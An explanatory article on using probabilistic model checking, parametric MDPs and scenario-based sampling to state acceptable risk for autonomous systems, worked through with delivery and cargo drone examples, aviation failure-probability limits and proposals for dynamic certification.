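# Using formal methods to state acceptable risk and uncertainty about where a system will operate

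## Models, specifications and limits on risk

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system and its requirements precisely enough for a computer to check whether the description meets the requirements. Engineers have used them on integrated circuits, network protocols, pacemakers and satellites. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that someone tries, a formal check covers every run that the description allows.

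Such a check has three parts: a model of what the engineers know about the system and its surroundings, a specification that states the requirement in mathematical or logical form, and a procedure that decides whether the model meets the specification. If it does not, the procedure can often return a counterexample, a specific run of the model that violates the requirement. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) cautions that if the model does meet the specification, the guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system. For example, if the engineers left rain out of the model, their proof does not show that the system is safe in rain.

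Writing a specification can be useful before any tool is run, because it can reveal conflicts between rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from Singapore's handbooks for learner drivers. One handbook advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. A car that meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line has to break one of the two rules, unless the lane is unusually wide. A human driver simply goes round, but a programmer has to decide which rule takes priority, and should do so before the car is on the road.

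### A drone over five intersections

A delivery drone, for example, might cross five road intersections on its way to a customer. At each one, it loses its radio link with probability p and must then land on the spot. Each time it lands, it hits a ground robot with probability 0.1, independently of other landings, and this counts as a crash. Otherwise, it reconnects and continues. The operator will accept a crash probability of at most 0.01 per trip.

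This is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The chain has seven states: the five intersections, Crash and Goal. From any intersection the drone moves to Crash with probability 0.1p, and otherwise to the next intersection or, after the fifth, to Goal. The number of times it has already had to land doesn't affect these probabilities. That assumption would fail for a real drone with a draining battery, unless the modeller added the battery's charge to the state.

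The requirement concerns what happens over time, and for that engineers use temporal logic. "Eventually A", written F A, holds for a run if A is true at some point in it. "A until B", written A U B, holds if B becomes true at some point and A is true at every step before then. These operators describe single runs, and "this drone never crashes" is a demand that no real drone could meet on every run. The logic PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace to work on the reliability of computer networks, among other things, therefore puts a probability limit in front. The operator's requirement becomes:

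`P≤0.01 [ F Crash ]`

In words, the probability of eventually reaching Crash is at most 0.01.

The drone gets past one intersection with probability 1 − 0.1p, and past all five with probability (1 − 0.1p)⁵. With p = 0.01, the crash probability is 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.0050, which meets the limit. With p = 0.05, it is 1 − 0.995⁵ = 0.0248, which exceeds it. A computer can get the same numbers by working backwards. For p = 0.01, the chance of a crash from the fifth intersection onward is 0.001, from the fourth it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999, and so on back to the start. The same method, written as a set of equations with one unknown per state, still works when the chain has branches and loops and no simple power formula exists.

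There is a hole in this specification: a drone that never takes off would meet it perfectly. Designers usually want the job in the formula as well:

`P≥0.99 [ ¬Crash U Goal ]`

The sign ¬ means "not", so the drone must reach the customer without crashing, with probability at least 0.99. In the toy chain, the two formulas are equivalent because every trip ends in either Crash or Goal. They differ once the drone can choose to wait.

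A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the chain by letting an agent choose an action in each state. Suppose the drone can fly the direct route, where p = 0.05, or take a detour over seven intersections where p = 0.01. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Flying direct gives the 0.0248 calculated earlier. The detour gives 1 − 0.999⁷ = 0.0070, so the longer route is safer and meets the limit.

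The drone meets the limit under at least one policy, but not under every policy. Whether some policy meets a limit and whether every policy does are both standard questions, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the software tool Storm. An engineer who controls the choices asks the first question. If someone else controls them, such as an attacker on a network, the engineer has to ask the second.

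This computation is called probabilistic model checking, and it can be done exactly or to a set precision. The running example in the Storm tutorial is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. Real applications can be much larger. Researchers who analysed how Bluetooth devices find each other built chains of more than ten billion states. Storm's default precision is one in a million, and when Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the computed winning probability was 0.5815. An error of that size matters little for a board game, but anyone checking a limit of one in a billion has to pay attention to the precision setting.

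### Where the limits come from

The example uses 0.01 because it makes the arithmetic easy; the logic does not require that value. An operator who flies 200 trips with p = 0.01 should expect about two crashes. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a crash dents a robot or injures a child.

Established engineering ties the permitted probability of a harm to its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) point out in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* that the EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Many technical standards use "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how probabilistic model checking can be used with them. In an early case, researchers checked two contrasting designs for an airbag system against the relevant standards and then worked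 out precisely what caused the violations.

Civil aviation has the best-known scale. The version below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on how makers of large aeroplanes can show that their systems are safe enough.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
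| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure in the last row, one per billion flight hours, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aeroplane can have many of them.

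The FAA also explains where the figure of 10⁻⁹ came from. In the 1960s the British regulator, working on the certification of Concorde, took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million flight hours. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this figure proved onerous, so the regulator assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹. The values have stayed the same since because the safety achieved in service, with these numbers and the qualitative rules around them, has been acceptable. That is a decent reason to keep them for aeroplanes, but it does not carry over to a technology with no service record.

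The FAA does not treat a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also prohibits any single failure from leading to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The same generally applies to a single failure combined with an operating condition, unless that condition is itself extremely remote. If a drone's crash counted as catastrophic, the toy drone would probably break this rule for any realistic p, because one lost link is enough to cause a crash when the robot is underneath, which is one time in ten. The formula with the 0.01 limit does not cover this. Another specification would be needed for how many separate things must go wrong before a crash.

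The FAA accepts Markov models as one method of analysis, and recommends them where simpler failure diagrams cannot easily handle the transitions between states. It also wants analysts to check that a failure and an operating condition are independent before multiplying their probabilities. The result in the toy example depends heavily on that multiplication. Suppose the robot uses the drone's radio network and stops wherever the signal is bad. It is then more likely to be under the drone when the drone has to land. If the probability of that is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the drone with the good link (p = 0.01) crashes with probability 0.0248 and fails the requirement, although every component works as well as before.

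### Chance and ignorance

So far p has been a known number, but in practice an operator may face two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the link will drop at the third intersection on Tuesday's trip is a matter of chance, called aleatoric uncertainty, and measuring p more precisely will not settle it. The operator may also not know what p is in this neighbourhood, or which neighbourhood the next customer lives in. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and measuring helps reduce it. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of computer-controlled physical systems, attributes epistemic uncertainty to incomplete knowledge and lists verification among the things it limits.

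A drone can meet the crash limit on average across neighbourhoods and still exceed it in one of them. Suppose four trips in five are in suburbs, where p = 0.01, and one in five is in a city centre, where p = 0.05. The crash probability of a randomly chosen trip is then 0.8 × 0.0050 + 0.2 × 0.0248 ≈ 0.009, so the drone passes. In the city centre, however, it crashes about two and a half times as often as the limit allows. A regulator who saw only the average would not know to keep the drone out of the city centre.

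MDPs handle chance well, but they do not account robustly for ignorance, according to *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings and colleagues, 2023). They assume that the transition probabilities are known precisely. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that robust MDPs drop this assumption and let the probabilities lie anywhere in a given set. The simplest set is an interval. If the operator knows only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the crash probability lies between 0.0050 and 0.0248, and a cautious analyst uses the upper end and fails the drone.

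Small uncertainties in a model's probabilities can change its results considerably. When Volk and colleagues replaced the 1/6 probability of each die face in their board game with a range from 5/36 to 7/36, the best player's probability of winning ranged from 0.4315 with the least favourable die to 0.7961 with the most favourable. This variation in the die affected the result much more than the player's strategy did. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) stresses that in safety analysis, too, results from probabilistic model checking depend strongly on whether the model's probabilities match the real system. One response is to start from experts' estimates and revise them with data from the running system.

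Aviation regulation handles uncertainty about operating conditions more directly. The FAA has analysts assume a probability of 1 for conditions that the aeroplane is designed to meet, such as ordinary icing. For some other conditions, it lists accepted values. The value for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing is either 1 in 100 flights or 3 in 1,000, depending on the source. For air colder than −70 °C, the entry is "No accepted standard data", and an applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 has to justify it. This gives applicants a reason to collect the missing data. However, the approach requires a list of conditions to start from, and Zanotti and colleagues doubt that anyone could draw one up for general-purpose AI.

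### Three jobs

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators approve autonomous systems step by step, for particular uses in particular contexts. They claim that formal methods can support this by specifying how much risk is acceptable, identifying failures in a way that points to a remedy, and representing the uncertainty of deploying one system in many different settings. Worked cases, from delivery drones to general-purpose AI, are a more demanding test of this claim than toy examples, which make all three tasks look easy.

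Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that formal methods offer no guidance on how to translate values and acceptable risk into a model. A formula can express a limit on risk once someone has chosen it. The Concorde regulators had accident figures to start from. When a case's specification includes a number, it is worth asking who chose it and on what grounds.

An analysis can also find a failure without showing how to fix it. An engineer can learn from the figure 0.0248 that the drone fails, but not what to change. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a more useful result, from a self-driving car with three sensible parts. A planner drew the path. A safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, the car could not steer sharply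 enough, so it strayed towards the barrier and braked, and at the lower speed it could steer even less. It could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths, rather than an inherent flaw in the software design, so the engineers knew what to change and could leave the rest alone.

Uncertainty about the setting is easy to write as an interval, such as "p lies between 0.01 and 0.05", but the interval is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Those measurements came from neighbourhoods where someone has already flown, so the interval may not hold in others.

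## A delivery drone above a ground robot

Regulators usually certify a machine once, by testing it against a fixed list of requirements. Ufuk Topcu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin and one of the four people who proposed dynamic certification, compares this to a final exam (The Daily Texan, *engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). This works well for a machine that stays the same and operates in the conditions of the test, but a delivery drone may get new software every month, and its owner may want to move it from a suburb to a city centre.

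Bakirtzis and colleagues therefore want regulators to approve pairs of a use, such as delivering parcels, and a context, the setting in which the drone does that job. Dynamic certification means repeatedly revising the list of permitted pairs as evidence comes in. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that starts in rural areas in daylight and later gets permission for denser areas or for night flights. Overseers can withdraw a permission if performance drops or new risks appear.

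The toy drone from the previous section shows why the pair should include the use. If at most 1% of its trips may end in a crash, the drone can cross ten intersections per trip in the suburbs but only two in the city centre, where it loses its link five times as often. A regulator could permit long trips in the suburbs and short ones in the city centre, instead of approving or rejecting the drone as a whole.

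Dynamic certification is modeled on drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for use in restricted contexts, then gradually widens the approval as monitoring and further studies show that the drug is safe and works. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" for dynamic certification, though they accept that the drug procedures would not carry over directly. A drone's software, unlike a drug's molecule, may change during its trials.

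### Three stages of testing

Designers first write down the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the environment it should tolerate. They can change any of these later.

Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. The designers check that the modules work together and build a formal model of the system. For the drone, this could reveal locations where it gets stuck. Transitional testing moves to the real world under tight control, for example in an industrial park with little public traffic. The testers deliberately put the drone into hard situations to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the drone does its actual job in the permitted contexts, under close monitoring that the overseers relax as they learn more. This stage should also catch cases where the system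 works exactly as designed but its users had a different idea of success.

After testing, the designers may return to the model, for example if the drone loses its link in the industrial park more often than they assumed. Bakirtzis and colleagues want modelling to start early because a design change is cheapest before anyone has built the hardware.

### The drone's mission

In the worked example, a drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same streets. The drone may fly only while it has a radio link. It loses the link with probability p1. When that happens, it lands on the spot and stays down until it reconnects, which it does with probability p2 at each step. It counts as a crash if the robot is in the same place as the landed drone. The specification is again `¬Crash U Goal`, meaning no crash until the goal.

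The model represents the streets as a grid, with one square for each intersection. A state records the drone's square, the robot's square and whether the link is up, so a five-by-five grid would have 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 states. The drone's designer does not control the robot, so models it as moving at random. The designer also assumes that the flight controller can get the drone safely from one square to the next.

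Nobody knows p1 and p2 at this stage, so the model is a parametric MDP, an MDP in which some probabilities are left as unknowns. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) lists failure rates, packet loss and environmental conditions among the quantities that engineers rarely know precisely. A parameter can also stand for a design choice, such as the error rate of a camera that the team has yet to pick.

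To analyse the model, the designer picks values for p1 and p2, which leaves an ordinary MDP for the Storm model checker to solve. Conceptually, the calculation works backwards from the goal, as it did for the Markov chain, but in each state it compares the available actions and keeps the one with the highest probability of success. It repeats this until the probabilities settle, which gives the best achievable probability of success for those two values and a policy that achieves it. Solving the model again for other values of p1 and p2 gives a curve.

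The best policy can change along the curve, as *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) points out for parametric MDPs in general. The toy drone, for instance, could choose between a direct route and a longer detour with a better link. If p is unknown on the direct route, that route is safer only while p is below about 0.014. Above this value the best policy is to take the detour, and the lowest achievable crash probability stays at 0.0070 however high p gets.

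### Where the 93% comes from

Bakirtzis and colleagues begin with a single parameter by setting p1 = p2, as a designer might who thinks that both probabilities depend on signal strength. The best policy then completes the mission at least about 93% of the time, whatever the shared value is.

Setting p1 equal to p2 is an odd assumption. A strong signal should make lost links rare and reconnection quick, so p1 ought to fall as p2 rises. If the two are equal, the drone either rarely loses its link but sits in the road for a long time when it does, or loses it constantly and reconnects almost immediately.

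An extended version of the toy example shows how much this can flatter the result. Instead of a fixed 0.1 chance of a crash per landing, let the robot arrive with probability 0.02 in each minute that the drone is on the ground. If it does not arrive, the drone reconnects with probability p2, and otherwise waits another minute. The probability c that a landing ends in a crash then satisfies

`c = 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − p2) × c`, which gives `c = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × p2)`.

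With p2 = 0.2, c is 0.093, close to the old figure. With p2 = 0.05, it is 0.29, because the drone spends longer in the robot's way.

If p1 and p2 both equal p, the probability of a crash at one intersection is p × c, which rises with p but never exceeds 0.02. Over five intersections, the drone succeeds at least 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time, even if it loses its link at every one. This minimum no longer holds if the two probabilities can differ. With p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.05, the drone succeeds on only 46% of trips. The 93% minimum in the published example may have a similar cause.

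Dynamic certification allows for this kind of correction. In the example, later tests show that p1 and p2 differ, so the designer returns to the model and computes the probability of success across values of both. The designer can then use the results to set a condition for safe deployment, such as p1 ≤ 0.15. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest that the current design might meet this condition in suburbs but need changes for cities. They offer 0.15 as an illustration and do not derive it from a stated limit on crashes.

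### From a crash limit to a radio measurement

The original toy example is simple enough to do that derivation by hand. The crash probability over its five intersections must be at most 0.01:

`1 − (1 − 0.1p)⁵ ≤ 0.01`

`1 − 0.1p ≥ 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.99799`

`p ≤ 0.0201`

The limit on crashes has become a limit on lost radio links. The suburbs, with p = 0.01, are within that limit, but the city centre, with p = 0.05, exceeds it.

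This helps the operator, who can measure a radio link without endangering anyone. With test flights alone, the operator would need 299 trips in a row without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash probability is below 0.01, and would have to start again in the next neighbourhood. However, the shortcut is only as accurate as the rest of the model. For the robot that stops wherever the signal is bad, and so is under the drone half the time, the same crash limit requires p ≤ 0.0040.

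With two unknowns, the condition also depends on how fast the drone reconnects. In the extended example it is

`p1 ≤ 0.0020 + 0.098 × p2`

A drone that reconnects with probability 0.5 per minute can tolerate losing its link at up to 5.1% of intersections, but if that probability is 0.05, the limit falls to 0.69%. A condition on p1 alone, like the published p1 ≤ 0.15, has to hold for the slowest reconnection the drone will meet.

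*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes the general version of this calculation. A probability limit divides the possible parameter values into an accepted and a rejected region. For small models, a tool can compute an exact formula for the boundary. For larger ones, it covers most of the space, for example 95%, with boxes that it can prove to be acceptable or not, and leaves the rest undecided. Proving something about a whole box is stronger than computing points on a curve, because the limit could be violated between two points. One technique treats the parameter values as if an opponent chose them, which turns the box into an MDP without unknowns. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) uses this technique with Storm.

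The early algorithms could handle only a few parameters. Jansen and colleagues recall a reviewer who called the topic "a fun problem that is unlikely to ever result in practical advancements". Current tools can analyse some models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

### Changing the drone or the street

The derivation also shows how much the operator would have to change to meet the limit. A crash needs a lost link and a robot underneath, so the product of the two probabilities must be at most 0.0020 at each intersection. In the city centre, the operator can meet this limit by cutting p, the probability of a lost link, from 0.05 to 0.0201. Bakirtzis and colleagues mention two ways to improve the link: a more reliable radio, which changes the drone, and more signal towers, which change the context. The operator in this toy example could also leave the link alone and keep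 the robot away from the flight path, so that a landing hits it at most 4% of the time.

Cities also have roofs, and if the drone can land on them safely, it can wait on one until the robot is far enough away before flying to the next. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe a policy of this kind whose success does not depend on p1 or p2, provided p2 is not zero (a grounded drone that never reconnects never arrives). This removes the need to test the model for many values of p1 and p2. It is the neatest of the three remedies, and it means that a dense city can be safer for the drone than a suburb.

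However, the drone may have to wait a very long time. The formula `¬Crash U Goal` contains no deadline, so a delivery satisfies it no matter how late it is. Suppose the robot is at the customer's door and leaves with probability 0.1 each minute. The drone waits ten minutes on average, but about 4% of the time it waits more than thirty. If its battery allows only thirty minutes of waiting, the drone fails the requirement that 99% of trips succeed. To meet the requirement, it would need a battery that allows 44 minutes. Bakirtzis and colleagues foresee the long waits and suggest adding the battery's charge to the model as another parameter, which could change the acceptable contexts again.

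Designers can look for this sort of trade-off more systematically by checking several requirements at once. Chi and colleagues give the example of a tester who samples packet loss and interference in a communication protocol and checks both the reliability and the delay of delivery each time. Their method estimates how many random samples the tester needs before few violated requirements remain undiscovered. Checking the roof-hopping drone for delay as well as crashes would have exposed the long waits immediately, but someone still has to think of delay as a requirement first.

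### When the drone does not know p1

Storm computed the policy for each point on the drone's curve using known values of p1 and p2, which the real drone may not know. Suppose the toy drone has a northern and a southern route, each with five intersections. On some days p is 0.01 in the north and 0.05 in the south, and on others the values are swapped. For each kind of day there is a policy with a crash probability of 0.0050, so the drone passes for both. But a drone that has to pick a route without knowing which kind of day it is cannot meet the limit of 0.01 on both. If it always flies north, its crash probability is 0.025 on days when p is 0.05 there. If it tosses a coin, its crash probability is 0.015 every day.

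The requirement can be that each parameter value has some policy that works, or that a single policy works for every value. Mallik and Žikelić define a form of satisfaction of the first kind, and their algorithms return the policy as a formula into which the user inserts the parameter values. This helps if the drone can measure its link before take-off. If it must leave without that information, it needs the second kind, which van de Glind and colleagues call "robust" satisfaction. The published curve covers only the first kind. The stages of testing proposed by Bakirtzis and colleagues are meant to narrow down p1 and p2 before the drone gets its permission, but signal strength can also change from day to day.

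The grid is another weak point. Bakirtzis and colleagues defend it by arguing that an agent that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in the real one. That seems right, but it only supports using the grid to reject designs. A drone that passes could still fail in the street, where there are gusts, cables and children. Even assuming that the robot moves at random may understate the risk, because a delivery robot heads for front doors, as does the drone.

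A more detailed model would be harder to analyse, and critics of formal methods usually complain that they do not scale. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that this is not a problem for dynamic certification, because the model only has to supply part of the proof and testing supplies the rest. Modellers can concentrate on the behaviours that lead to losses, and regulators can simplify the environment or limit what the system may do on its own. An even weaker requirement is to prove only that the system returns to normal after something goes wrong.

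This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on tests, and many tests are needed when failures are rare. Showing that the crash probability is below 0.01 takes about 300 trips without a crash, and showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000. A partial model saves most of that testing only where its assumptions are correct. Tools are also becoming less dependent on grids. Mallik and Žikelić's method handles continuous positions and movements, although their experiments so far are on random walks rather than drones.

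### Who chooses the limit

If the operator in the toy example raises the crash limit from 0.01 to 0.025, the system passes in the city centre even though the drone, the robot and the radio are unchanged. Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that formal methods do not settle whether a crash limit of 0.025 or a success rate of 93% is acceptable.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would have a public authority fix an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies. Engineers would then compute an upper bound on the actual failure rate. Levy and Perl want to keep the two steps separate because the first is a value judgement with consequences for civil liability. They find that no major framework for regulating AI has yet stated acceptable risk in measurable terms. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) similarly concludes that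 research can identify technical limits but regulation has to define the acceptable risk, and it recommends involving society in the definition.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places setting the criteria for acceptable risk before the assessment. This is in some tension with dynamic certification, in which requirements may change as testing goes on. Revising p1 after new measurements is good practice, but revising the crash limit after the drone has failed it turns the safety standard into a formality. A dynamic scheme could respect the order by letting the permitted contexts change freely while requiring a separate, public decision to change the limit.

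### Renewing an approval

Criticism of one-off approval is now common. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification based on a snapshot before deployment as a poor fit for systems whose models and surroundings keep changing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework for inspection robots that combines formal proofs from the design stage with evidence from operation.

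Proposals differ on how much to redo after a change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers repeat the whole certification procedure whenever their software agent or its operating environment changes. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues would have developers document and test only the changed parameters, then check that the earlier guarantees still hold. This takes much less work, and a new signal tower is the ideal case because it affects only the radio link. But a software update might change where the drone lands and therefore its chance of hitting the robot, and the developer might not think to measure that chance again.

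An approval could also lapse without anyone reporting a change. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, makes authorization depend on current operating data, so the authorization in effect expires when the data no longer support it. How soon that happens depends on which data the overseers collect. If the toy drone's suburb deteriorates to p = 0.05, the operator would wait about 40 trips on average for the first crash. Lost links would rise from one in twenty trips to one in four, so an overseer who tracks them could withdraw the permission long before the crash count revealed the change.

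Topcu now leads a US Department of Defense project on dynamic certification with researchers from six universities. In the Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), Topcu says the project's central question is what is currently known about a system's behaviour, under what conditions and with what confidence. Nat Levy's *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that one research direction is how safety guarantees degrade outside tested conditions. The drone example does not address this question. The team will explore its ideas in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures. David Fridovich-Keil, an aerospace engineer at Topcu's university, told The Daily Texan that dynamic certification is hard and unsolved, and that even what is possible remains an open question.

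## A cargo drone in changing weather

The delivery drone in the previous section had only two unknown probabilities, so its designer could compute the chance of success for many values of both. Weather is harder to treat this way, because it affects a drone everywhere along its route and changes from day to day. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, study a drone that must carry a load from one end of a valley to the other. Their model has 900 parameters, whose values depend on the day's weather.

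The model represents the valley as a three-dimensional grid. At each step the drone chooses to move one cell north, south, east, west, up or down. The wind may also push it one cell downwind, with a probability that depends on the wind speed. A state records the drone's position, the current weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction, which makes about 10,000 states. The 900 parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how the weather may change during the day. Once they all have values for a particular day, the model is an ordinary MDP, and Storm can compute the best policy for that day.

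### A limit for each day and a limit on days

Under the specification, the drone passes on a given day if some policy has a probability of at least 0.9 of taking it to the target while avoiding the obstacles. It must pass on a large enough share of days, and Badings and colleagues give 90% as an example.

Requiring the drone to pass in all weather would be simpler, but too strict to be of much use to an operator, who can keep the drone on the ground during a storm. There may be a rare storm in which no policy works, and a drone that fails only in that storm, once a decade, would get the same verdict as one that fails every day.

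An interval MDP, which gives a range for each wind probability, can instead make the analysis too pessimistic. Most practical methods for such models treat the uncertainty in each state as independent, so the worst case can combine winds that never occur together. Suppose the drone has to pass one obstacle on the north side of the valley and another on the south side. If the wind blows towards an obstacle, the drone hits it with probability 0.08; otherwise, it never hits it. On any given day the wind blows either north or south throughout the valley, so only one obstacle is dangerous and the drone succeeds with probability 0.92. If the analysis lets the wind blow north at one obstacle and south at the other, the worst-case probability of success is 0.92² ≈ 0.85, and the drone fails the analysis even though it meets the requirement in either wind.

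A parametric MDP avoids this because the same parameter can appear in many states. If one parameter stands for the north wind, it takes the same value at both obstacles. Badings and colleagues mention a similar case in computer networks, where a channel loses packets at the same rate whether the packets are tests or useful data.

### Satisfaction probability

The share of days on which the drone can pass depends on how likely each kind of day is, so the model needs to include those probabilities. An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution over its parameter values. Its satisfaction probability is the probability that the drone can pass on a day drawn from this distribution.

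The toy drone with the five intersections shows how satisfaction probability differs from an average. Its average crash probability of 0.009 was within the limit of 0.01, but its satisfaction probability is only 0.8, because it exceeds the limit in the city centre, where it makes one trip in five. Satisfaction probability also depends heavily on the distribution of link loss. The drone can tolerate losing its link at no more than 2.01% of intersections, so if the rate were instead equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 5%, its satisfaction probability would be about 0.25.

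Satisfaction probability doesn't show how far a day falls short. A day on which the best policy succeeds with probability 0.89 counts as a failure, just like a day on which it succeeds with probability 0.1. The measure also doesn't show whether the bad days are scattered over the year or come in one long run, which would matter a lot to a clinic waiting for medicine.

The calculation takes one line for the toy drone but is infeasible for 900 parameters, because the exact formula for the probability of success grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Badings and colleagues say the box-covering method from the previous section cannot handle more than tens of parameters, so they use sampling instead.

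### How the sampling works

The procedure draws the weather for N days independently from the distribution. For each day, Storm fills in the 900 values, solves the resulting MDP and computes the best achievable probability of success. The day passes if this probability is at least 0.9. A statistical bound then turns the count of passes and failures into a statement about all days. The method needs only sampled days, not a formula for the distribution.

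Suppose first that every sampled day passes. Imagine all possible days ranked from easiest to hardest, and pick some share η, such as the easiest 80%. A randomly drawn day falls within this share with probability η, so all N days do so with probability η^N. In every other case at least one sampled day is harder than the easiest 80%. Since the drone passed on that day too, it would also pass on all the easier ones, and so on at least 80% of days. The conclusion can therefore be wrong only with probability η^N. To be right with confidence β, set

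`η^N = 1 − β`, which gives `η = (1 − β)^(1/N)`.

Ten days without a failure give a lower bound of η = 0.1^(1/10) = 0.794 at 90% confidence. This means the drone can pass on at least 79.4% of days, and bounds calculated this way are wrong at most one time in ten. At 99% confidence the bound falls to 0.631. A hundred days without a failure give 0.977 at 90% confidence and 0.955 at 99%. The 299 crash-free trips in the previous section come from the same formula, with η = 0.99 and β = 0.95.

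The argument doesn't depend on the value 0.9. An operator could instead calculate the drone's probability of success on the hardest of the 100 sampled days, say 0.86, and promise at least that probability on at least 95.5% of days. Badings and colleagues state the formula this way, with the worst sample setting the limit. This is mathematically valid, but a regulator may not want the applicant to base a safety limit on the test results.

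The formula does not include the number of states or parameters either, even though the model has 900 unknowns. Each day, however complicated, counts as one pass or one failure. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. A larger model does take longer to check for each day. In other tests in the same study, 1,000 samples took about a third of a second for a model with 1,304 states and more than two and a half minutes for one with about 866,000.

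### Allowing for failed days

Usually some sampled days fail. If k of the N days do, Badings and colleagues take as their lower bound the value of t that solves

`(1 − β)/N = Σ C(N, i) × (1 − t)^i × t^(N−i)`, summed over i from 0 to k.

The right-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the drone can pass on a share t of days. With 20 failures in 100 days and 90% confidence, the left-hand side is 0.1/100 = 0.001, and the solution is t = 0.654. If the drone could pass on only 65.4% of days, the chance of 20 or fewer failures would be one in a thousand. At 99% confidence the bound is 0.622. With two failures in ten days, the same rate in a smaller sample, the bound at 90% confidence is 0.388.

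The underlying theorem requires the analyst to decide before sampling how many failures to set aside, but nobody knows that number in advance. The 2022 article therefore applies the theorem to every possible number at once and divides the 10% allowance for error equally among them, which is why a confidence of 90% requires odds of one in a thousand. The Concorde regulator divided the allowable accident risk among a hundred failure conditions in much the same way. The resulting theorem replaces an incorrect one from an earlier conference paper.

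The division makes the bound safe but more cautious than necessary. If the limit of 0.9 is fixed beforehand, each day is either a pass or a failure, like a coin toss. More failures always lower the bound, so the bound can be false only if the number of failures is at or below a particular cut-off, and the whole 10% can be assigned to that one event. The left-hand side is then 0.1, and 20 failures in 100 days give a bound of about 0.74. The difference is large for small samples but only about one percentage point for samples of several thousand.

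To check the method, Badings and colleagues tried it on models with so few parameters that box-covering also works. One was a two-parameter model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication. Box-covering placed the satisfaction probability between 0.537 and 0.587. Sampling 25,000 parameter values placed it between 0.547 and 0.583, with 99.99% confidence in each bound. The results are consistent, and sampling gave the narrower range here.

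### Results for the valley

The drone faced three distributions of weather. In the first, all weather conditions were equally likely in each zone. In the second, wind pushing the drone north was twice as likely as wind in the other directions, and in the third, the same was true of wind pushing it west. The lower bounds below come directly from the study. The upper bounds come from applying the same method to the share of days on which the drone cannot pass.

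| Weather | Lower bound on share of days passed | Upper bound | Approximate share of sampled days passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions equally likely | 0.906 | 0.946 | 93% |
| More wind towards the north | 0.770 | 0.832 | 80% |
| More wind towards the west | 0.768 | 0.831 | 80% |

Each bound holds with 99.99% confidence. By the example standard of 90% of days, the drone narrowly meets the requirement in evenly mixed weather. It fails in the other two cases, because even the upper bounds are well below 0.9.

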